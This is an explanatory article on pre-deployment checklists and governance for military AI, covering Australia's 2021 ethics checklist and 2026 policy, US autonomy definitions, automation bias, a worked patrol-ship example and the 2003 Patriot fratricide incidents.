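# Pre-deployment checklists for military AI

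## What a pre-deployment checklist for military AI is

A pre-deployment checklist for military AI is a fixed set of questions or tasks that someone must answer or complete before an armed force puts an AI system into operational use. Four questions are central: where the system will operate and against whom, what kinds of decision it will make or support, how people will work with it, and what protects it from misuse by its own side and deception by an enemy. These questions paraphrase part of a six-item checklist proposed in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a report that Australia's defence science agency released in 2021. The last question is widened here to include the enemy.

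An example shows what the questions are for. Suppose an army buys an image classifier, software that labels what a drone's camera records, to spot military vehicles in open desert. It does well in the army's desert tests, and an official approves it. A year later, a unit takes it to a city.

Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. In the desert, 2,000 of every 10,000 objects in view are military vehicles, so the software produces 1,800 correct flags and 160 false ones, and a flag is right about 92 per cent of the time. In the city, only 50 of every 10,000 objects are military vehicles, so the same software with the same error rates produces 45 correct flags and 199 false ones, and a flag is right about 18 per cent of the time. If the approval had recorded "open desert" as the place of use, the commander in the city could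 at least have compared that with where the software was being used.

### Testing, and failure outside the training conditions

That arithmetic is probably too optimistic, because the error rates would probably also get worse in a real city. A machine-learning model picks up correlations in its training images, and some of them, such as a dark shape on pale, even ground, hold only where the images were taken. The model may then perform poorly on inputs that differ from its training data. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched in 2023, lists this brittleness among the common limitations of machine learning. The classifier would still label the city footage, and it might give no sign that anything was wrong.

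Test and evaluation means the trials that establish whether a system performs as required under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the score, because a system that scores 90 per cent in the desert may perform differently elsewhere. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that whether a system may be used rarely depends on its design alone, and usually depends far more on the context and limits of its use. GC REAIM cite a framework by Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf that yields 75 military contexts, each with its own requirements. GC REAIM also want armed forces to repeat the trials after significant updates, and more often for systems that continue learning in the field.

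### Who decides

The classifier is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts, labels, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision. Such systems go back to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-written decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues separate military systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets, and argue that an objection to one type will not always apply to another. That is a good reason to make a project team write down the type of decision the system supports, since "it supports targeting" could describe a tool that transcribes radio traffic or one that ranks buildings to bomb.

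The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how sophisticated the technology is.

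A system with a "human in the loop" waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a "human on the loop" acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

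The same machine can be used with different degrees of human control. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator has to make the final decision on each target. A specification sheet is therefore not enough to establish how people will work with a system, and someone also has to describe the procedure.

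A delay between spotting a target and attacking it can also make it unclear whether a human selected the target. In a scenario from the same article, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive's definition leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for each tank separately, and so would a checklist answer that read only "a human selects the target."

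The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and not, as many people believe, a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In 2016, the United States described this phrase as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting.

These definitions may not last. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced an order to update the directive within 90 days. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Targeting doctrine is also changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, described an April 2026 revision under which AI could start actions while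 humans monitor, although the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This matters for checklists because many of the strictest procedures apply only to weapons, so targeting software classified as decision support can be deployed without going through them.

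### Automation bias

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person checks the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough, and GC REAIM expect stress and speed to make it worse. They also warn of a related effect called anchoring, in which a machine's first estimate of casualties can skew a commander's later judgement even after new data contradict it. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, add the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people never trust the output.

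The desert classifier could plausibly lead analysts to trust it both too much and too little. An analyst who has looked at several hundred correct flags may stop zooming in to check them, and may keep skipping that check when the classifier is used in a city. After a week of seeing it flag delivery vans there, the same analyst may start to ignore every flag, including the few that matter. A useful answer to the question about people would therefore go beyond "A trained operator reviews all outputs" and include how many flags an analyst has to check in an hour, what other information is on the screen, and whether the analyst has time to disagree.

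### Where the checklist sits in a system's life

A military system starts as a requirement, passes through design, testing and approval into use, and ends in retirement or sale. A pre-deployment checklist is most useful when started early, although its name suggests a single moment just before use, when much of the system is hard to change. GC REAIM wants developers and officials to find risks early and not leave them to end users, who may have little power to fix a design flaw. Devitt and colleagues also meant their method to be used from design to deployment, alongside the technical risk documents that developers already write. A team that finds at the requirement stage that its data cover only open desert can still collect images of cities, but a team that finds this out the week before deployment can only restrict the approval or delay.

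The answers on a checklist also go out of date as suppliers update software, enemies adapt, and units move. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest using rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how troops may use force, to keep an approved system within its limits, for instance with a geofence (a boundary outside which an AI weapon may not operate) or a time limit after which a human must check in. They also worry about countries selling or donating old systems to less advanced militaries. Because the buyer will use the system in a new setting, they recommend testing it again and retraining it before any sale, which means starting the checklist over.

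The project manager or the contractor usually fills in the answers because they know the system best, but they also want it approved, which is a fairly obvious weakness. The readers are procurement officials deciding whether to buy the system, legal advisers, testers, and eventually the commander who will use it. GC REAIM notes that commanders and operators need qualified people at hand who can explain technical documents in time to be useful.

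Who can reject a system over a poor checklist answer varies widely. The 2021 Australian report records the views of a workshop and is not official policy, so a poor answer in its checklist did not by itself stop a system from being deployed. A ministry that writes the same questions into a contract has more leverage because it can decline to buy. France set up a permanent defence ethics committee in 2020, but its role is to advise the minister.

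One kind of review is a treaty obligation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The aim is to identify an unlawful weapon before anyone uses it.

### Four forms

People use the word "checklist" for at least four different kinds of document.

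The simplest checklist is a short list of steps, like the one a pilot runs through before take-off. Persi Paoli and Afina propose similar standard operating procedures for AI, with system checks before each mission, a named authority for switching the system on, and instructions for manual override. Such a list suits a task that people repeat under time pressure, when they might miss a step if they relied on memory. It is too short to explain why the system should work in a particular setting, such as a city.

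Some checklists leave space for written descriptions. The Australian checklist is mostly of this kind. A project team has to describe the military context and explain the decisions and the part that people play. The quality of the result depends heavily on the writer, who can fill the space with a vague phrase such as "various operational environments". Civilian developers use a comparable document, the model card, which is a structured summary of a model's performance, limits and intended uses. GC REAIM judges that model cards alone are not enough for military use, where readers also need to know how well the model withstands spoofing, deception and electronic warfare, and much of that information may be classified.

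A long list of questions reduces the dependence on the writer. CNA (2022), an American research organisation, compiled one to help officials apply the Pentagon's five principles for ethical AI. One question is whether everyone from commanders on the scene to engineers and acquisition officials has had training in the law of armed conflict. Another is whether control of the system could pass to someone else without specific authorisation. CNA also set out three responses to a worrying answer: find an alternative, reduce the risk, or determine whether the decision-maker would take responsibility for it. Answering a very long list takes a lot of work, which gives people a strong incentive to paste in old answers.

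The last form is a review that ends in a signature. A named official reads the evidence and approves or refuses, so it is clear who made the decision. The British policy JSP 936 and the American Directive 3000.09 both require reviews. However, a signature adds no information about the system, and a busy official may sign based on a one-page summary.

Real procedures often mix these. The ATRACT Project, which is developing an AI decision-support system for drones, uses a short tick-list to record whether the team has addressed the main ethical matters, and a much longer document in which the developers give the detail. The pairing is sensible because ticks are easy to audit and the longer document lets the auditor read the detail behind them.

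### Four levels at which a checklist can work

A checklist can "work" at four levels, and evidence that it works at one level is often weak evidence that it works at the next. The cases in the following sections are judged on all four.

1. People complete it. The evidence is a file with every answer filled in, which is easy to collect and easy to fake.
2. It changes the design or the approval. For the classifier, this would mean that the team added images of cities, or that the official approved it for desert use only. The evidence is a record of what people altered, restricted or refused because of an answer. If no project ever changes, either every project was sound or nobody was reading.
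3. It changes what operators do. The unit in the city leaves the classifier switched off, or its analysts check each flag against a second source. Forms cannot show this. Logs, incident reports and after-action reviews might, and so might an experiment with operators.
4. It reduces harm or improves military results: fewer strikes on delivery vans, or more of the right vehicles found.

A checklist can succeed at one level and fail at the next. An official may restrict the classifier to the desert, but the unit in the city may never receive the document that says so. Operators may also follow every new instruction and get no better results if the instructions address the wrong risk.

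People care most about the fourth level, which is also by far the hardest to establish. Serious incidents are rare, armed forces classify the records, and few commanders will send out half their units without the checklist for comparison. GC REAIM also found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. Without knowing how the AI itself affects civilian harm, it is difficult to say how much a checklist has added.

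## The Australian checklist of 2021 and the policy of 2026

The Australian checklist came out of a workshop on the ethics of military AI, held in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. Plan Jericho, an innovation programme of the Royal Australian Air Force, started planning the workshop in 2018, and the defence science agency and a research centre for autonomous systems joined the following year. The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including the armed services, Boeing, BAE Systems, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a dozen universities.

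The organisers wanted evidence as well as opinions. Participants sat at eight tables and used a shared online platform to post short claims, which the organisers called hypotheses. Each hypothesis had to be one that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers' example was that dogs should be the only pets allowed in an aircraft cabin. Other participants voted on each claim, linked to evidence for or against it, and rated the evidence.

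Devitt and colleagues report that 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes. To pass, a hypothesis needed the agreement of more than 80 per cent of voters, more than 11 contributors, at least three pieces of evidence, and a high enough score for the weight of that evidence. A dozen people with three well-rated links might therefore pass a hypothesis, and the evidence ranged from peer-reviewed papers to blog posts and Wikipedia. Devitt and colleagues call the data patchy. Devitt had co-designed the platform and headed the company that licensed it, and she declared this to participants.

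The organisers drew up twenty topics from the hypotheses that passed and from later consultation with defence officials. They grouped the topics under five headings, or "facets": responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The topics include whether commanders understand AI well enough to answer for it, whether a supplier could introduce a hidden flaw, and whether weapons could use AI to recognise a red cross or a surrender.

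The organisers then wrote the checklist themselves, so the votes are better evidence for the topics than for the checklist. Nobody at the workshop tested whether a team that answered the questions would build a better system. Most checklists probably start as a list that someone thought sensible, but the organisers called their method "evidence-based", which readers could easily take to mean more than it does.

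The checklist, which was never official policy, was still under internal review when the report came out, as iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* told readers at the time. In paraphrase, its six items are:

- A. Describe the military context of use.
- B. Explain which types of decision the AI supports.
- C. Explain how the AI fits with its human operators, and what protects it against misuse.
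- D. Name the ethical framework or frameworks in use.
- E. Bring in subject-matter experts during development.
- F. Verify and validate the system by suitable methods.

None of the checklist's six items covers who is responsible for the system, whether its use is lawful, or what records it keeps, although responsibility, law and traceability are three of the five facets. A footnote comes closest, suggesting that the experts in item E might include a lawyer.

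### Item A: the military context

For help with item A, Devitt and colleagues refer the team to the eight "contexts" used to organise the workshop, where each table took one. Four concern operations in the field. Force application means attacking, and includes autonomous weapons and software that estimates collateral damage. Force protection includes automatic guns for close defence, camouflage and decoys. Force sustainment means supply in the field, including driverless resupply trucks and casualty forecasts. Situational understanding includes software that labels video, detects enemy deception or predicts what a group will do next.

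The contexts away from the front are personnel (for instance, AI that helps decide promotions), enterprise logistics (depot maintenance, national fuel needs) and business process improvement (a chatbot that answers questions about policy). The eighth context is "other".

The organisers adapted this list from the Australian Defence Force's six warfighting functions but left out command, because they thought it overlapped with all the others and would have confused people, especially the civilians. They admit that the choice was somewhat controversial, because there was significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function. The omission may have been reasonable for a workshop, but it is awkward in a form, because a team building software to help a general choose between two plans has no obvious category. The team would have to split its answer between force application,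 which includes planning tools, and situational understanding, which includes support for command and control.

A bigger problem is that the eight contexts sort systems by their job, not their setting. The image classifier from the earlier example belongs under situational understanding both in the desert and, a year later, in the city, where most of its flags are wrong. A team could therefore pick the correct context and still leave out the setting, the one fact the commander needed. Devitt and colleagues caution that the list is not necessarily suitable as a universal scheme, but item A offers no other aid.

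### Item B: the type of decision

The aid for item B is better. It is a taxonomy of decision problems that Tristan Perez, a specialist in the assurance of autonomous systems, presented at the workshop, and it draws on a 2009 textbook by French, Maule and Papamichail. It separates decisions by how many parties make them, whether they come once or in a sequence, and whether the parties are in conflict or trying to agree:

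- One party deciding once, such as whether to carry on with a mission after conditions change, or whether to use a particular weapon against a hostile target.
- One party deciding repeatedly, such as managing supplies over weeks, or guiding a missile to a fixed target.
- Several parties with separate aims, such as two governments negotiating over a contested stretch of sea, one aircraft chasing another, or autonomous vehicles avoiding collisions while each pursues its own mission.
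- Several parties who need to agree, such as the members of the UN Security Council, or a mixed group of crewed and autonomous vehicles settling how to engage a target.

These distinctions affect how far a tester can rely on a test score. If software makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and it cannot correct them, it will make twenty choices in a row without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Real errors are rarely independent, and a missile can often correct its course, so a tester has to run whole sequences to find the true figure.

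A score from a static test is an even less reliable guide to performance against an opponent who adapts. An aircraft that escapes by turning left will turn left again, and the 95 per cent came from trials in which nobody was trying to escape. Less obviously, agreement between vehicles can also mislead, because if four vehicles run the same software, their four votes for attacking a target may amount to only one independent assessment.

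The taxonomy does not account for reversibility, however. It puts continuing a mission and firing a weapon in the same category, although a commander can reverse the first decision ten minutes later but never the second. It also leaves out how much time the decision-maker has, how much worse one kind of error is than another, and whether the machine or a person makes the final choice.

The organisers did at least consider time pressure. Elsewhere in the report they discuss the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's computer records showed a civilian transponder signal, yet several crew members remembered the aircraft as an F-14, and some reported that it was descending when it was climbing. Devitt and colleagues suggest that a decision aid could have shown the contrary evidence to the captain,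 who was under attack from speedboats and had grounds to expect a coordinated assault. They add that he might not have had time to weigh several scenarios. The taxonomy would accurately classify his decision as a party deciding once about a weapon, but would omit nearly everything that made the decision hard.

### Item C: two demands in one sentence

Item C covers two separate subjects in one sentence. It begins with how the AI "integrates with human operators", which is about helping well-meaning people make good decisions and is tested by watching operators at work. It ends with "countermeasures to protect against potential misuse", which is about people who use the system wrongly or without authorisation and is tested by trying to break in. A psychologist might answer the first part and a security engineer the second. Because the two share a sentence, a team can write carefully about its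 display, say nothing about misuse, and still appear to have answered item C.

The report has useful material for the half about people. Workshop participants wanted an AI system to report how confident it is, and Devitt and colleagues distinguish confidence that a label is right from confidence that the object belongs to any category the system was trained to recognise. Many classifiers cannot supply the second kind, because their last step, a formula called softmax, turns the raw scores for the known categories into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a classifier trained only on tanks and trucks gives a tractor a raw score of 3 for "tank" and 1 for "truck". Softmax turns those scores into 88 per cent tank and 12 per cent truck. There is no percentage for "neither", so an operator who sees "88 per cent" cannot tell that the classifier was never trained on tractors. Someone who answers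 item C with only "the system displays its confidence" would leave this limitation out.

Devitt and colleagues also warn that people usually learn a new tool by watching it succeed, which teaches them little about its limits, and that too much explanation can overload them. They accept that adding a person does not always help, because some missile defences have to respond faster than anyone can.

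The checklist describes misuse more narrowly than the report does. The report's topic "misuse and risks" includes hacking and poisoned training data. In the chapter on law, Devitt and colleagues note that an enemy could paint a protected symbol on an ordinary target to fool an AI, which would be perfidy, a war crime in some forms. A team that used only the six checklist items could reasonably take "misuse" to mean an employee using the software without permission, and so fail to consider what an enemy might do.

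### Items D to F

Item D covers ethical frameworks. The report compares five, including Australia's civilian AI principles and the Pentagon's AI principles, and lists no equivalent in either of these two for the facet of law. A team could therefore satisfy item D by copying out one of these two frameworks in full, without writing anything about the laws of war.

Items E and F are instructions, so a team can answer each with "done". Item E suggests specialists in fields such as military ethics, human factors and data science, but the form does not have to record what they advised or whether anyone heeded it. Item F calls for verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need), but the form does not have to include the test results. The report acknowledges that a learning system can meet far more situations than engineers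 can list, and that tests offer only limited guarantees about a system that keeps adapting in places nobody foresaw.

### A completed example

The table below fills in items A to C for an invented system, using invented figures. The system is software on a patrol ship that combines data from radar, cameras and the identity signals vessels broadcast, and ranks approaching small boats by how likely they are to attack.

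| Item | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Context | Force protection in a range of maritime environments. | Patrol ships escorting merchant ships through one strait, in waves up to 1.25 metres. There are usually 40 to 60 fishing boats in radar range, and few broadcast an identity. We expect attackers to hide among them and come in groups of up to ten. We trained and tested on recordings made in this strait from March to August. Do not use the software in harbours, in other waters or in the winter fishing season until we have tested it there. Crews may fire only in self-defence. |
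| B. Decisions | Single decision-maker, multi-stage. | The software ranks boats and recommends no action. The officer of the watch decides whether to hail a boat or turn away, and can reverse either decision. Only the captain decides whether to fire, which nobody can reverse. A boat first seen at five nautical miles and doing 30 knots comes within one nautical mile in eight minutes. Hailing it, waiting for a reply and firing a warning shot take about four, which leaves the captain about four to decide. |
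| C. People | A human remains in control at all times. | One operator sees the ranking beside the raw radar and camera pictures. Operators in our trials could check about one boat a minute, so the screen highlights only three. Before reporting a boat to the captain, the operator must find something in the radar or camera picture that supports its rank. If the software fails, the crew goes back to the ordinary radar plot, which it practises every week. |
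| C. Misuse and deception | Passwords and encryption protect the system. | The software stops ranking when the ship leaves the strait. The captain can override this, and the log records it. Because an enemy can fake an identity signal, a friendly signal never lowers a boat's rank. Decoys remain a problem: in a trial with four of them, the real attacker fell out of the top three in 6 of 20 runs. We have not fixed this. |

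The weak answers give a reader nothing to act on, although all of them could be true and the one to B applies the taxonomy correctly. With the useful answer to A, an official can approve the software for one strait and one season, and a captain ordered elsewhere has a reason to stop and ask. The useful answer to C describes a design that the team changed because of what it found. The screen highlights three boats because an operator can check only about four in four minutes.

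The developer could not have written the useful answers alone, because only crews know how long hailing takes, and somebody had to play the enemy to get the decoy result. A contractor hoping for approval also has more reason to omit the decoy result than any other, which is a good reason to have someone else run that trial.

These answers still leave questions. The software switches itself off outside the strait, so it needs the ship's position. If it gets this from satellites, an enemy who jams or fakes the signal might be able to switch it off in the middle of an attack. The completed form would also have to be secret, because an opponent who read it would learn exactly how many decoys to bring.

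### The risk matrix and the contractor's plan

Devitt and colleagues published the checklist with two companion tools. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the agency behind the report, offered all three to AI project managers and teams.

The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a table with a row for each activity in a project. Its eight columns list the activity, ethical issue, risk, planned actions, timeline, expected outcome, person responsible and current status. For the patrol ship, a useful row would include a description of the decoy problem, a date for a second trial, the name of the engineer in charge and the status "open", so that a manager could see the problem was still unsolved.

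The risk column is a problem because it covers only risk "to the project objectives". On a strict reading, the chance that a captain kills a fisherman counts only so far as it would set back the project. The report's sample row, on unjust bias in an algorithm, fits this reading. The risk is rated "high" and the action is to evaluate the bias and remove it, but the example of a good outcome is more support from stakeholders. *Trusting technology to wage war*, a 2024 article, may help to explain this. It describes trust as central to military AI because personnel have to be willing to use the technology and the public and allies have to accept it. Winning acceptance often goes together with reducing harm, but a team can win acceptance without reducing harm.

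The other tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger projects. The report includes a draft "data item description", the part of a defence contract that specifies a document the contractor has to deliver. The draft turns the checklist into obligations. For example, item B of the checklist is a prompt to explain the types of decision, which becomes a requirement that the plan "shall describe the nature of decisions" that the software will make or support. If the government put this into a contract, a contractor who skipped the question would have failed to deliver what it had agreed to.

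The draft also fixes several weaknesses of the checklist. It adds "environments" to the question about context, a modest improvement on the eight contexts, and gives human integration and misuse a clause each. It requires contractors to state when in the design they will run legal and ethical tests, how they will supervise subcontractors, and how they will work out what training operators need. It also restores the subjects that the checklist dropped, by requiring contractors to say how they will establish who is responsible for the AI, how people can use it lawfully and how it records its actions. Officials could also use the plan when preparing an Article 36 review, which would connect it to a process with legal force.

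One weakness of the plan is that its clause on misuse covers only countermeasures "within the AI software", so a contractor could leave out locked doors, standing orders and training. A more serious weakness is that nearly every clause requires a description but none sets a standard for it. A contractor could argue that the sentence "A human remains in control at all times" satisfies the clause on operators. A project also needs the plan only if its ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", which the report does not define. The draft was visibly unfinished, and it cites an Australian framework for ethical AI with the document number "XXXX".

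### From the checklist to the policy of 2026

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) repeated the six items unchanged. A 2022 case study by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, described the method's use on a real product, Athena AI. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* applied it to an imagined command system. A Responsible AI in Defence Toolkit followed in 2023.

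The Department of Defence released its official policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), in March 2026, though its copyright date is 2025. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered the policy on 19 March. The policy's list of related documents includes Australia's civilian AI principles and several international declarations, but neither the 2021 report nor the 2023 toolkit. A project team that started from the policy and followed its references would therefore not find the six items.

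The policy covers every stage of a system's life, from research to decommissioning, and all kinds of AI, from weapons to office software. It applies to the department, the armed forces and the agency acquiring Australia's nuclear-powered submarines. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, follows its own framework.

Everyone else must use AI lawfully, with controls in proportion to the risk, and must follow five principles: accountability, reducing bias and unintended harm, explainability, attention to the effects on people, and reliability and security.

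The policy's main innovation is the Accountable Officer, a named official who is accountable for an AI capability at its current stage of life. The policy gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples. As the patrol ship's software moved from purchase into service, accountability would pass from one official to another, and the department would have to document the transfer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer would have to write down the software's risks, limitations and controls, formally accept them, and tell the successor about them. An officer who delegates the work remains just as accountable.

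The 2026 policy's duty to pass on limitations partly addresses a failure that the 2021 checklist could not prevent, in which someone writes down a restriction but the people who need it never hear about it. The duty runs from one Accountable Officer to the next, and a capability manager may be several ranks and a few thousand kilometres away from the ship. For the captain and the operator, the policy requires training and support in proportion to the risk. The Accountable Officer decides whether that includes telling them about the decoys.

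The Accountable Officer must also choose a suitable "control model", which describes how people and the AI interact, how people keep control while it is running, and how it deals with other machines. The examples are direct human oversight (a human in or on the loop), teams of humans and machines, and teams of machines alone. This covers roughly the same ground as the first half of item C. The patrol ship's software would probably count as human in the loop, and still would if its screen highlighted thirty boats instead of three, so the label does not show whether an operator can check what the software highlights.

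The controls include test and evaluation, reviews after incidents, and reporting, and some must be in place at every stage. For AI in a weapon system, personnel must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when the system needs an Article 36 review. The ranking software does not fire weapons, so this duty applies only if the software and the ship's gun count as one weapon system. The policy includes no test for deciding whether they do.

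The policy is strong on matters the checklist left out. It assigns responsibility, restates the legal duties and requires records. It is vague on matters the checklist covered specifically. On operating context, it requires little more than that AI perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", and on enemy action, little more than "resilience to change or interference". It does not address types of decision, and it has no questions to answer or form to fill in. It also does not explain how to rate a risk as low or high, which controls go with each rating, how often to repeat a test, or who can overrule an Accountable Officer who accepts too much risk. The 2021 draft left its threshold blank, and the 2026 policy does not give a number either.

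### Is the policy too thin?

Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, wrote that the policy draws on those of Australia's closest allies but reads more like a statement of intent. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, calls it the right policy but says that, from a soldier's point of view, it lacks a standard for judging someone who has seconds to authorise a strike on a target recommended by a coalition partner's AI. A commander would look first for a procedure for AI-derived recommendations in the Australian doctrines on targeting and on the law of armed conflict. According to the article, neither doctrine closes the gap, and work to translate the policy's principles into doctrine is still under review.

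In the policy's defence, an eleven-page document that covers both missiles and payroll software cannot contain a procedure for each. Top-level policies usually leave the detail to lower ones. This one commits the department to strengthening its existing controls or creating new ones as needed, and it makes the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. Naming a responsible official before writing the forms is sensible if someone then writes them.

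iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption* reports that the department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told a parliamentary committee that adoption had sped up sharply over the previous three months. He said the department relies on the Australian Signals Directorate for access to the most advanced commercial models. The directorate would arrange that access under its own framework, and the department would use the models under the 2026 policy, so information about a model's limitations could be lost at another handover. Crozier also said that a good open model can do very well with an excellent "harness", the software that connects it to an organisation's data and systems. If so, a checklist answer that describes only the model omits much of what determines how the system behaves.

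Some proposals would make the policy more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi proposes minimum data standards that a higher-risk system would have to meet before anyone could authorise its deployment. It would be easier to tell whether a project had failed such a standard than whether it had failed to be "proportionate". In *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, Turillazzi also urges Australia to commit publicly to never automating certain decisions, much as the United States and China have affirmed that humans will make the final decisions on nuclear weapons. Such a rule would need something like item B, because nobody could enforce it without a record of which decisions each system makes.

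### Electronic warfare

Other critics think the policy already requires too much. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* is about electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's equipment. Its author, whose company works on such systems, accepts that controls should depend on risk and welcomes the inclusion of the most advanced models, but argues that the duties of traceability and accountability fit poorly with systems that adapt during use. A jammer may meet an unfamiliar radar and work out a response far faster than a person can read an alert, and by evening it may behave differently from the version that passed its tests that morning. The article contrasts Australia with the US Army, which in February 2026 dropped detailed specifications for electronic warfare and instead invited companies to propose solutions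 to broad problems.

This objection is partly right. Devitt and colleagues observed in 2021 that people in electronic warfare increasingly rely on autonomous systems because they cannot process the signals fast enough themselves. Requiring an officer to understand each change of signal would make an adaptive jammer useless. But the policy may not require this. It requires a traceable relationship between a system's inputs and outputs, and a log of what the jammer received, what it sent and which software version it was running might be enough. The American comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a system bought under a loose specification can still be subject to strict rules for testing and use.

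One argument for keeping electronic warfare under the same rules as everything else is that a jammer can do serious harm without firing anything. It can disrupt the satellite navigation of a passing airliner or cut off the radios of friendly troops, and if it wrongly identifies a transmitter as an enemy radar, someone may bomb the transmitter. Devitt and colleagues add that attacks in this field can be hard to attribute, which complicates efforts to control escalation and makes good records more valuable. An exemption would also give suppliers a reason to relabel other products as electronic warfare.

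The policy has no scale for matching procedures to risk, which proportionate controls need if they are to settle the dispute. With such a scale, officers could use a light procedure for a jammer on a remote training range and a heavy one for a jammer near an airport. Without official guidance on whether a jammer is low-risk, an Accountable Officer who will personally answer for it may well choose the heaviest procedure available, while one under pressure to deliver it quickly may choose the lightest. The policy provides no basis for judging either choice a mistake.

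## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003: context and type of decision

In about ten days in the spring of 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a Patriot battery finds and identifies targets by radar and passes them to a computerised control station that manages the launch. The 2003 software applied programmed rules and did not learn from data, so few people would call it AI today. But its failures had a lot to do with where the army used it and what kind of decision it left to the crew.

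According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths.

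### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first loss. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

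The software recognised missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado coming in to land met these criteria. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but could use it only if they knew the set had failed. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although if the set had no power, it probably could not have answered in that mode either.

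The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The crew had completed their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and did not focus on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

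In its own investigation, US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working transponder would have prevented the shot, but some transponders will fail in a war with tens of thousands of flights, and this battery had almost nothing else that could have caught the mistake.

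### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders had meanwhile added a safeguard. Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, the tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted spot, it switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on an F/A-18, killing the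 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

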